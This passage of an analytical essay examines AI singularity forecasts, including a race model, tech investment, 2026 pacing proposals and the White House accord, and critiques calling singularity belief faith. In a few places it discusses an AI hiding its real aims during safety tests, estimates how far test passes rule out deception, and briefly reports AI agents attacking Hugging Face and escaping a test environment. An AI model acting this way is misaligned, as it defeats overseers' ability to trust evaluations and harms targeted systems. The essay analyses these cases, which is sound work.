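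He builds on the sociologist Jens Beckert's idea of "fictional expectations", from a 2016 book. Beckert argues that because investors often can't calculate the odds of something that has never happened, they have to imagine a particular future and act as if it will occur, much as a reader accepts the world of a novel. Such an expectation is fictional because nobody can check it yet, though it may turn out to be right. A pharmaceutical company also relies on one when it pays for a trial.

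Calling forecasts "deep hype" is a stronger accusation, because "overpromising" implies that the technology will deliver less than promised. Belsunces Gonçalves shows that AGI's promoters benefit from uncertainty, but not that they have promised too much. His account also fits some forecasts better than others. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "Powerful AI", his term for something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive within one to two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He hedged with "could", but by the middle of 2028 anyone will be able to see whether such a system exists. Altman's claim in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff has already started is a much better example of deep hype.

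### Why a doubter may race

Competition can make people act on a forecast they don't believe. Suppose that companies A and B each see only a 20 percent chance that an all-out effort would produce superintelligence. The effort costs 10 units. If superintelligence proves achievable, the first company to build it gains 100 and the other loses 60, and if both try, each is equally likely to be first. If neither tries, nothing changes. When both race, each can expect

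0.2 × (½ × 100 − ½ × 60) − 10 = −6.

The table gives the expected result of every combination.

| | B races | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A −6, B −6 | A +10, B −12 |
| A waits | A −12, B +10 | A 0, B 0 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by racing and 0 by waiting. If B races, A loses 6 by racing and 12 by waiting. So A should race whatever B does, and B should do the same. Both then lose 6, although both would have got 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

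With these payoffs, racing is the better choice in every case for a company that puts the chance above 12.5 percent. A company that puts it at 20 percent therefore acts the same as one that puts it at 90 percent, and an observer can't tell from their behaviour which one thinks the outcome is likely.

The result depends on how much it matters to be first. If the winner gained 30 and the loser lost only 10, a company would have to put the chance above 50 percent for racing to be its best choice whatever its rival did. In most industries, the second company to develop a product can still do well. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Such a short lead is worth little unless the leader's AI can use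 those months to pull away, as believers in an intelligence explosion expect. The doubter in the table disagrees with believers about the probability but still accepts their view of how much it matters to be first.

In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview published by Schneider, Amodei compared powerful AI to suddenly acquiring a country of 10 million people, each a Nobel-level expert in every field, and said it would bring great economic, scientific and military power. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that he still opposes a pause in AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

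The table partly supports Vinge's 1993 argument about competitive advantage, since neither side has to think success is likely to have a reason to race. But his conclusion that a singularity will happen if it can doesn't follow if someone can change the payoffs. A fine of more than 10 units for racing would make waiting the better choice whatever the other side does. The hard part is enforcing the fine on everyone, including foreign governments.

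Companies can't easily solve the problem among themselves. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product may break competition law. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise AI laboratories on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

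### What three trillion dollars shows

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments.

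The companies could be spending sums like this to meet ordinary demand, though people often take the spending as proof that they expect something enormous. Customers already pay for AI that writes code and answers questions, and a data centre can serve them whether or not superintelligence arrives. The long leases fit this explanation fairly well, because a company that expected the world to be unrecognisable by 2030 would have little reason to commit to paying rent in the 2050s. But landlords and power companies may insist on long contracts whatever the AI companies expect.

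The five companies may also be hedging. Their commitments average about $600 billion each. Suppose a company with commitments of that size expects ordinary business to earn back only $500 billion. If AGI would be worth $5 trillion to the company, a 2 percent chance of achieving it would cover the remaining $100 billion in expected value (0.02 × $5,000 billion = $100 billion). The returns and the probability in this example are invented, but they show how a board could approve the spending while thinking AGI very unlikely.

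The total is therefore poor evidence that executives expect a singularity. How they divide the money would be more informative. Spending on computers that serve paying customers suggests demand, while a company that kept increasing its research spending despite disappointing sales would be showing more faith in AGI. Investors in young AI companies are a different case, because people who buy shares in a company whose stated goal is AGI are at least paying for the possibility that it will succeed. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that one such company, OpenAI, raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up.

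Whatever the original motive, the commitments make it harder to change course. An executive who has signed a 30-year lease has a reason to keep defending the forecast that justified it. Suppliers hire staff to fill the orders, and local governments plan for the power demand and tax revenue. This is van Lente's requirement on a very large scale, and it involves many people who have never had to form an opinion about AGI.

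### Forecasts that provoke resistance

An expectation can also lead people to prevent what they expect, in which case f(p), in the notation used above, falls as p rises. Suppose a runaway feedback loop in AI research has a 60 percent chance when nobody expects it and a 10 percent chance when everyone is certain of it, so that f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Only a forecast of 40 percent would then remain accurate once everyone believed it. If a forecaster convinced everyone that the chance was 80 percent, the actual chance would fall to 20 percent.

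Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. It may come before any technical threshold is reached, or without one. The reaction has to become powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone doesn't qualify. He criticises scenarios in which society drifts passively into the control of machines, because disruptive technologies have often met organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 to the screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. Resistance could halt the technology, fail, or provoke a backlash of its own, and Jedlička does not say which is most likely.

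Some of the resistance in 2026 came from inside the industry. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Altman said he agreed.

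On November 30 Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training or internally using advanced models, submit the models to independent testing, and host outside evaluators. The government could block models that testing showed to be unsafe. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, with an exception for safety work.

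The waiting period is aimed at the feedback loop. A 60-day wait before each model could work on its successor would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. Ord's analysis of generation times implies that growth could be very fast even with such a delay. Older models could also continue the research during the wait.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently rather than delay it. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

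A social singularity, as Jedlička defines it, had not happened by the end of November. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and legislators had proposed laws, but the industry as a whole was still building as fast as it could. The calls to slow down may have spread the expectation of an AI singularity, because when the head of an AI company asks for a speed limit on self-improving machines, listeners learn that an insider thinks such machines are near.

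If laws restrict AI research and it never runs away, sceptics can say it never would have, believers can credit the laws, and it will be hard to tell who was right. Similarly, companies and governments spent heavily before January 1, 2000 to stop computers from misreading the date, very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was real. Forecasters could reduce this problem by estimating the probability of runaway AI research in advance, both with restrictions and without them.

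### The White House accord

The American government responded to the calls for restraint with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) and MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) report. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Amodei.

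The companies that signed the agreement promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies could "define what counts as safety".

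In the race model, a promise without a penalty does not change any number in the table. But the accord's four layers concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, which matter whether or not a singularity is coming. The accord was not designed to slow anyone down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Of the five companies in Bloomberg's count, only Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had an executive among the signatories.

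The wording of the accord and of a related order may outlast the promises. On the same day, Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, states that today's systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that, for now, the order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, so an ordinary program that qualified as AI on September 28 counted as "Super Intelligence" two days later.

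Trump's explanation was mainly about the word "artificial", which he had told the United Nations made the technology "sound fake". So the order is weak evidence that his government expects a singularity, but it may still affect what others assume. An official who reads in a federal report that agencies use superintelligence every day could easily conclude that the third of the four claims, that superintelligence will follow human-level AI, is already settled.

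### Do insiders mean what they say?

Critics suspect that the leaders of AI companies talk about superintelligence because it raises the value of their shares and may help them shape the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video start-up, said that Amodei's proposals would let established companies write the regulations and shut out newcomers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposals. Executives have also spent money directly on politics. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports.

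The details of Anthropic's plans partly weaken Le Pogam's argument. The rules in the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. But the rules would apply to a newcomer only once it had grown large enough to challenge the leaders, and by then the leaders would have years of practice complying with them.

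Self-interest and sincere belief are also hard to tell apart because they often lead to the same actions. Someone who truly expects an intelligence explosion has good reason to want a careful company, preferably their own, to reach it first. Cases where the two conflict and someone gives something up are more useful for telling them apart.

Anthropic's delay is a modest example. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, and the company also paused new frontier releases until it was better at detecting misuse. But a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, which may have offset some of what Anthropic lost by the delay. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that it is racing to superintelligence while setting an example of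 responsible practice. OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns the day before the accord, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress. The cancellation also had a commercial cost, though releasing a faulty product would have been expensive too.

What employees say at work is weaker evidence of their beliefs than what they give up. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in those practices. As thezvi points out, a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. The same incentive could lead applicants to overstate their certainty about superintelligence.

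Some people have left jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused, so a wish to raise the company's share price can't explain his decision.

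## Is the belief faith or argument?

People who give up money or a career to warn about AI evidently believe what they say, but religious believers are often sincere too. Critics have long suspected that belief in a singularity is a kind of faith. Some say it resembles religious prophecy, some say believers have no evidence, some think forecasters choose dates to suit themselves, and others look for unexamined premises. Any one of these criticisms could be right even if the others are wrong.

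### Heaven in a computer

The religion scholar Robert Geraci uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a movement that grew out of popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), its followers believe that mind and body are separate, like software and hardware, and that people suffer because biological minds learn slowly and die with their bodies. They expect a glorious new world of computation to replace this one, and they expect people to enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

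Geraci finds the same pattern in Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears. In Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life. Kurzweil has played along with such comparisons, answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, according to Fisher and Severini.

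The likeness is real for Moravec and Kurzweil, but much weaker for other believers. Chan and colleagues' estimate of whether automated research would speed itself up does not depend on any of the four beliefs. A person can expect an intelligence explosion without disliking the human body or hoping to leave it. Some parts of the pattern are also very general, since dissatisfaction with the present, a sudden break and a new era appear in Marxism as well as in Revelation. The promise of escaping death is more specific, so it is better evidence that one tradition borrowed from the other.

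Even if the prediction were clearly borrowed from religion, that would not settle whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it resembled the creation story in Genesis. Astronomers later detected radiation left over from the hot early universe, and nearly all of them now accept that the universe began roughly as Lemaître described. Still, a resemblance to religion is a reason to check an argument more carefully, because people may find its conclusion attractive whether or not it is true.

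The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has examined the promise of immortality most closely. If engineers scanned a woman called Anna and ran two identical uploads, B and C, they couldn't both be Anna, because B and C would then be the same person, and they are separate programs that can hold different conversations. Neither has a better claim to be Anna than the other. Proudfoot argues that making only one upload doesn't solve the problem, because whether B is Anna can't depend on whether someone also ran C. Defenders of uploading can reply, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did in similar cases, that strict identity matters less than people think. If someone with Anna's memories and character lives on, that may be about as good for her as surviving.

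This dispute is about life after death, not the growth of machine intelligence. None of the four claims behind an intelligence explosion requires mind uploading, and Proudfoot accepts that her criticism does not show that the singularity hypothesis is false.

Proudfoot explains belief in digital immortality using terror management theory, the idea in psychology that people cling to world views that ease their fear of death. This may help explain Kurzweil's optimism, but people who expect AI to kill everyone get no such comfort from their belief. The anthropologist Beth Singler argues more broadly that anxiety lies behind both hopeful and despairing visions of AI, an explanation Geraci and Robinson also summarise. But if the same anxiety can produce opposite beliefs, it is hard to think of a belief about AI that would count against this explanation.

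The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a political version of the charge. In a 2024 paper they group seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to early twentieth-century eugenics. Fisher and Severini summarise them as arguing that techno-optimism owes less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new eugenics.

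If Gebru and Torres are right, the public has good reason to ask who chose AGI as a goal and whom it would benefit. The history they trace does not show whether AGI is achievable. Separately from that history, they object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because a test needs a defined purpose. That is a good reason to prefer narrower systems, but companies can build a system without properly testing it.

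### Belief without evidence

*Fideism* means holding a belief on faith, without support from argument or observation. The most direct attempt to show that believers in a singularity are fideists comes from the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and his coauthors. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, outline an argument that they developed in a 2012 paper with Paul Bello. It has six steps:

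1. The claim that a singularity will happen within, say, a century is "weighty-and-unseen", meaning that it entails a momentous event which nobody has observed.
2. There are only three views about what such a belief needs. Rationalists require a proof or argument, empiricists require direct perception of the event, and fideists accept the belief without evidence or even against it.
3. The abstract arguments for a singularity fail.
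4. Nobody has perceived a singularity, and what people can perceive counts against one.
5. Believers in a singularity are therefore fideists.
6. Fideism has no place in science and engineering, so nobody there should take the belief seriously.

The conclusion is about believers, and the 2012 paper leaves open whether a singularity will happen.

To support the third step, the 2012 paper attacks Chalmers's claim that people will build human-level AI. It asks readers to suppose that human minds can do more than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for example by completing infinitely many steps. AI could then never reach the human level if AI systems and the methods for building them are ordinary computation. The consistency of this supposition shows only that Chalmers's claim isn't certain, and he never said it was. He put the chance of human-level AI this century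 at more than one-half, and a possibility for which nobody has evidence should hardly lower that figure. In a reply to the paper, Michael Anissimov objected that decades of cognitive science give no reason to think brains compute in this way.

The paper's rule that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step favors its opponents too much, because a chain of uncertain steps is weaker than any one of them.

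The fourth step is less convincing now than it was in 2011. Bringsjord and Bringsjord's evidence was that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse, which was reasonable when conversation was one of AI's great weaknesses. If that failure counted against a singularity, AI's fluency today must count somewhat in favour of one. This fluency is better evidence for human-level AI than for an explosion, but it is still observational evidence, which believers supposedly lack.

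The most serious problem is in the second step, because the three options leave out much of ordinary science. A seismologist may expect a devastating earthquake on a particular fault within a century, based on records of past earthquakes and measurements of strain in the rock. The earthquake is momentous and unseen, and the seismologist can neither prove that it will happen nor perceive it in advance. If this forecast counts as an argument, so does an estimate of the returns to AI research, however uncertain. Calling the seismologist a fideist would mean that the word is no longer a criticism. Vinge made a similar point in his reply to the paper, where he called pure rationalism useless for discussing the singularity and recommended considering several scenarios and watching for symptoms of each.

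The fifth step doesn't follow either, because a belief that rests on a bad argument is not held on faith. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kempe had still not believed the theorem on faith, and other mathematicians proved it in 1976. If Thorstad is right that Chalmers's argument fails, Chalmers's belief, like Kempe's, rests on a faulty argument rather than on faith.

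The charge of faith fits better when applied to individuals. Someone who would still expect a singularity if every argument for it failed holds the belief on faith, even if they can recite the arguments. Vinge conceded that some people in technology are like this and thought it partly useful. He wrote that without some faith among entrepreneurs, there would be fewer failures, but the world would also lose or delay many inventions.

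The charge of faith also fits predicted dates better than it fits the general idea of a singularity. The 2012 paper criticises Alan Turing for predicting, without argument, when machines would pass his test of conversation. Selmer Bringsjord, who co-wrote the paper, had conceded in 1992 that a machine would one day pass, but he gave no timeline. Many people who can explain why AI might improve itself have much less to say about why this should happen in 2030 rather than 2060.

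### Dates within a lifetime

In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues at MIT who had publicly predicted that people would be able to upload their minds. She found that each predicted date matched the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later turned this observation into a law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the Maes–Garreau law, most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology are set for the latest date at which they could come true within the forecaster's lifetime.

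If that is right, the predicted wait should shrink as forecasters age. Someone who expects to live to eighty should predict a wait of nearly fifty years at age thirty, but less than ten at seventy.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this law in 2012. They took the 95 statements that gave a date for human-level AI from a collection of 257 about the future of AI, and compared the dates with the forecasters' life expectancies. Many dates fell well before the forecaster's expected death and many well after it, so the law did not hold. AI Impacts later reanalysed the data and also concluded that the law probably does not apply to predictions of human-level AI.

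Maes's list may still have been accurate. People can gain more from mind uploading than from AI in general, so they may be more likely to wish for an early date. Coincidence could also produce such a list, because AI forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead, as Müller and Bostrom noted. A 45-year-old who makes a typical forecast will therefore name about the year they turn 70. Only forecasts from much younger and much older people can distinguish wishful thinking from coincidence, and a short list of established professors may not include any.

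Famous cases can mislead in the same way, because the choice of people can make the law look true or false. I. J. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000, when he would be 84. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030, the last year of his forecast. Both forecasts roughly fit the law, but Kurzweil would have to live to 97 to reach his date of 2045.

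The law also explains little about the forecasts of 2026. Nearly everyone who expects AGI within five years expects to live to see it, whatever their age. Some of the earliest dates also come from people who dread the event. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unfortunately" happen in 2027 and that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Fear can also distort judgement, but not in the way Maes suspected.

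### Kelly's five assumptions

A person can argue carefully from a premise without noticing that it needs support. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions he sees behind the expectation that superhuman AI will soon take over. He thinks they have so little evidence that he compares the expectation to a religious belief. The table adds whether an intelligence explosion would require each assumption.

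| Assumption | Kelly's objection | Does an intelligence explosion require it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter exponentially | Only the resources that go into AI grow exponentially | No, acceleration could begin later |
| People will build a general-purpose mind like their own | Human minds are specialised, and every design involves trade-offs | No, skill at AI research might be enough |
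| Silicon can hold human intelligence | Thinking in real time depends on the material that does it | No, a machine can get the same results by thinking differently |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No known physical quantity is infinite | No, the limit only has to be far above people |
| Superintelligence could solve most major problems | Experiments take time, however clever the scientist | No, but a rapid change in the whole economy would |

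Kelly's last objection is the best of the five. He uses "thinkism" to mean the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and points out that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading and thinking. Kapoor and colleagues have since made much the same argument about clinical trials.

Kelly's first objection was fair in 2017 but is weaker now. He asked AI experts for any measure on which performance doubled at regular intervals, and they had none. Kurzweil told him by email that AI improves one level at a time while the effort needed for each level grows exponentially. The research group METR now measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before AI fails at it too often. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that this length was doubling every four months. The measure covers one kind of work, and a task that is twice as long isn't necessarily twice as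 hard, but it is the kind of evidence Kelly asked for.

Kelly also argues that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. Müller has a similar worry about Kurzweil and Bostrom, who both seem to assume that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale, and who don't discuss intelligence at any length in their books.

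That assumption is probably false, but superintelligence doesn't depend on it. Suppose one person scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for persuasion, and another scores 5 and 7. Neither is more intelligent overall unless someone decides how much each ability counts. A machine that scores 10 and 8 outperforms both people in each ability, so it is superior without any common scale. Superintelligence in the usual sense requires only this kind of comparison. Claims that a machine is a hundred times as intelligent as a person do require a common scale, and they deserve Kelly's criticism.

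Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. It is not the maximum for some abilities, such as chess, which computers play far better than any person ever has. Nobody has shown that the limit for scientific research is equally far above human ability, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at that limit.

In 2020 Müller judged that, despite some efforts, nobody had investigated the assumptions behind the singularity in detail. Researchers have since examined some of them, estimating how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find and testing whether AI can answer open-ended research questions. The concept of intelligence has had less attention, and most of the new work avoids it by measuring software efficiency or the length of tasks.

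### Technology with a will of its own

Fisher and Severini look for hidden premises in the way people write about history. They argue that Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind cofounder, avoids Kurzweil's idea of a cosmic destiny only by treating technology as a "Promethean monolith" with its own inevitable fate. This makes technology seem to act on its own and obscures the role of the people who fund and build it.

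A reader can check for this by restating the claim to include the people involved. "Superintelligence is coming" makes it sound like an event no one controls. "Several companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build superintelligence, and governments allow it" describes the same situation but makes clear that those companies and governments could decide otherwise. This hidden premise mostly affects the second of the four claims, that people will build human-level AI, because only that claim is about such decisions. Sceptics can use the same language. Kelly, who thinks superhuman AI is a myth, called his book about coming technologies *The Inevitable*.

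According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who thinks AGI is near has to show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows much the same course over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Certainty about AGI would require certainty about all three, and they consider such certainty closer to "a sort of faith in technology" than to science.

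Their requirements are reasonable for someone who is certain that AGI will arrive, but too strict for someone who only thinks it likely. If AI is already close to human level in most fields, a few more years of steady progress could be enough, without exponential growth or a theory of history. They also apply their criticism to sceptics. When Modis treats S-curves as the natural pattern of growth, he assumes the levelling-off that he is trying to prove. They conclude that science cannot prove either side right, but forecasts rarely need proof, and experiments can still make one answer more probable than another.

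*Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares an argument about dangerous AI with a defence of belief in God. Many people take terrible events that seem to have no purpose as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little of God's reasons to draw that conclusion. Bostrom similarly warned that a superintelligent machine's good behaviour during tests would be no reassurance, because the machine might be hiding its real aims until it was strong enough to pursue them.

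How far this protects the belief from evidence depends on how well the machine can deceive. If a safe system passes every test and a deceptive one passes each independent test with a probability of 90 percent, twenty passes reduce the odds that the system is deceptive to about an eighth of what they were (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the deceptive system also passes every test, the odds do not change, however many tests are run. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and their developers found out, so deception by today's systems is not perfect.

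Danaher concludes that if no test can reveal whether an AI is safe, people might either reject Bostrom's reasoning as absurd or take it as another reason to fear AI. He thinks both sides need to agree on when a mere possibility is enough to support an argument. The comparison concerns whether superintelligence would be dangerous, not whether it will arrive, so it doesn't show that Bostrom presumed a singularity.

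### Five texts put to the test

The table applies the four questions that help detect presumption to Vinge's 1993 paper, Bostrom's 2014 book, Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, and the 2026 study by Chan and colleagues. It also includes Kelly's article as an example of confident denial.

| Text | Premises | Probability or range | Other outcomes | What would change the author's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
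| Vinge, 1993 | Yes: four routes to superhuman intelligence, and competition between countries | Partly: between 2005 and 2030, without odds | Yes, but he later calls the event inevitable | Yes: computer hardware that levels off |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes: several routes, and a formula for speed | Yes: polls of experts, with a warning about them | Yes: slow and fast takeoffs, and a much later date | Partly: AI that is hard to improve, but with no way to measure this in advance |
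| Altman, 2025 | Partly: AI speeds up research and helps to pay for more computers | No | Hardly: neither a plateau nor a decision to stop | Partly: near-term predictions, but none that would show the takeoff has not begun |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Yes: an equation with terms that researchers can estimate | Yes: ranges for the returns to research effort | Yes: progress that fizzles, or a shortage of computing power | Yes: returns below 1 |
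| Kelly, 2017 | Yes: five counter-claims | No | Yes: many new kinds of mind, none better at everything | Partly: exponential gains in performance, but with no threshold |

Bostrom's formula divides the effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. The formula makes clear that sceptics have to show recalcitrance would be high, but in 2014 nobody had a way to measure it for AI. The returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues use are an attempt to measure something similar.

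Altman's essay does worst, although it makes testable predictions. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and suggested that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. AI's mathematical discoveries have confirmed the first prediction. But AI could produce new insights for decades without a takeoff, so this success only weakly supports his claim that one has begun.

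Kelly does about as well as the believers. He concedes that the five assumptions might turn out to be true, and he specifies a kind of evidence he would expect to see. But he gives no odds, and he bases his claim that no single machine will do everything better than people on a general rule about engineering trade-offs. The same language models have since become good at programming, translation and mathematics, which suggests that the trade-off is weaker than he thought.

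These grades are judgements, and they don't measure whether a text is right. Vinge does fairly well, but the period he forecast ends in 2030. The four texts that predict or study a singularity are also not a random sample of what believers write. Scholars and forecasters are more likely to state their premises than people who mention the singularity in passing, who can most easily take it for granted.

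### Forecasters who change their minds

Someone who holds a belief on faith should be slow to revise it in response to new evidence. The record of how people have revised their published views is therefore a useful test of whether they hold them on faith.

Kokotajlo has one of the best-documented records. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents set off an intelligence explosion in the middle of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". At the end of that year the group pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that this was largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.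 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives the new date for superintelligence as 2034 and quotes Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

Then the dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier, and in November Kokotajlo again expected an explosion in 2027.

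Changing a predicted date does not by itself show that a belief responds to evidence, because religious movements have done it too. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by March 1844. When nothing happened, his followers went back to the same biblical texts and settled on October 22. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, changed its dates before they had passed, and moved them later as well as earlier in response to new measurements. A group that only wanted to keep people alarmed would have had little reason to announce a delay of several years.

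Some of the reasoning is still hard to check. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo also lowered his bar for automated coding because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. He had required AI that could reliably complete tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced that to one year. The change saves about 1.6 doublings in task length (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). At four months each, that brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. The rest of the revision came mostly from data on how fast AI was improving.

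These revisions changed when the group expected an explosion, but not its belief that one would follow once AI could do the research. A more demanding test would be for its members to say in advance what result, such as low returns to research effort, would persuade them that no explosion was coming.

### The revisions of November 2026

The latest changes of mind followed a November 5 report by METR. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data because it could have helped competitors. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

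A doubling of speed is evidence that AI has begun to accelerate research, though growing computing power may also have contributed. It doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. If the returns to research effort are below 1, AI could double the pace and progress would then slow again. The report is a good reason to expect faster progress soon, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion.

Some doubters have revised their views, including Horvitz, the co-chair of the 2009 panel, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. He thinks AI will reach that level in AI research in a couple of years at most and "possibly only a couple of months", Buntz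 reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

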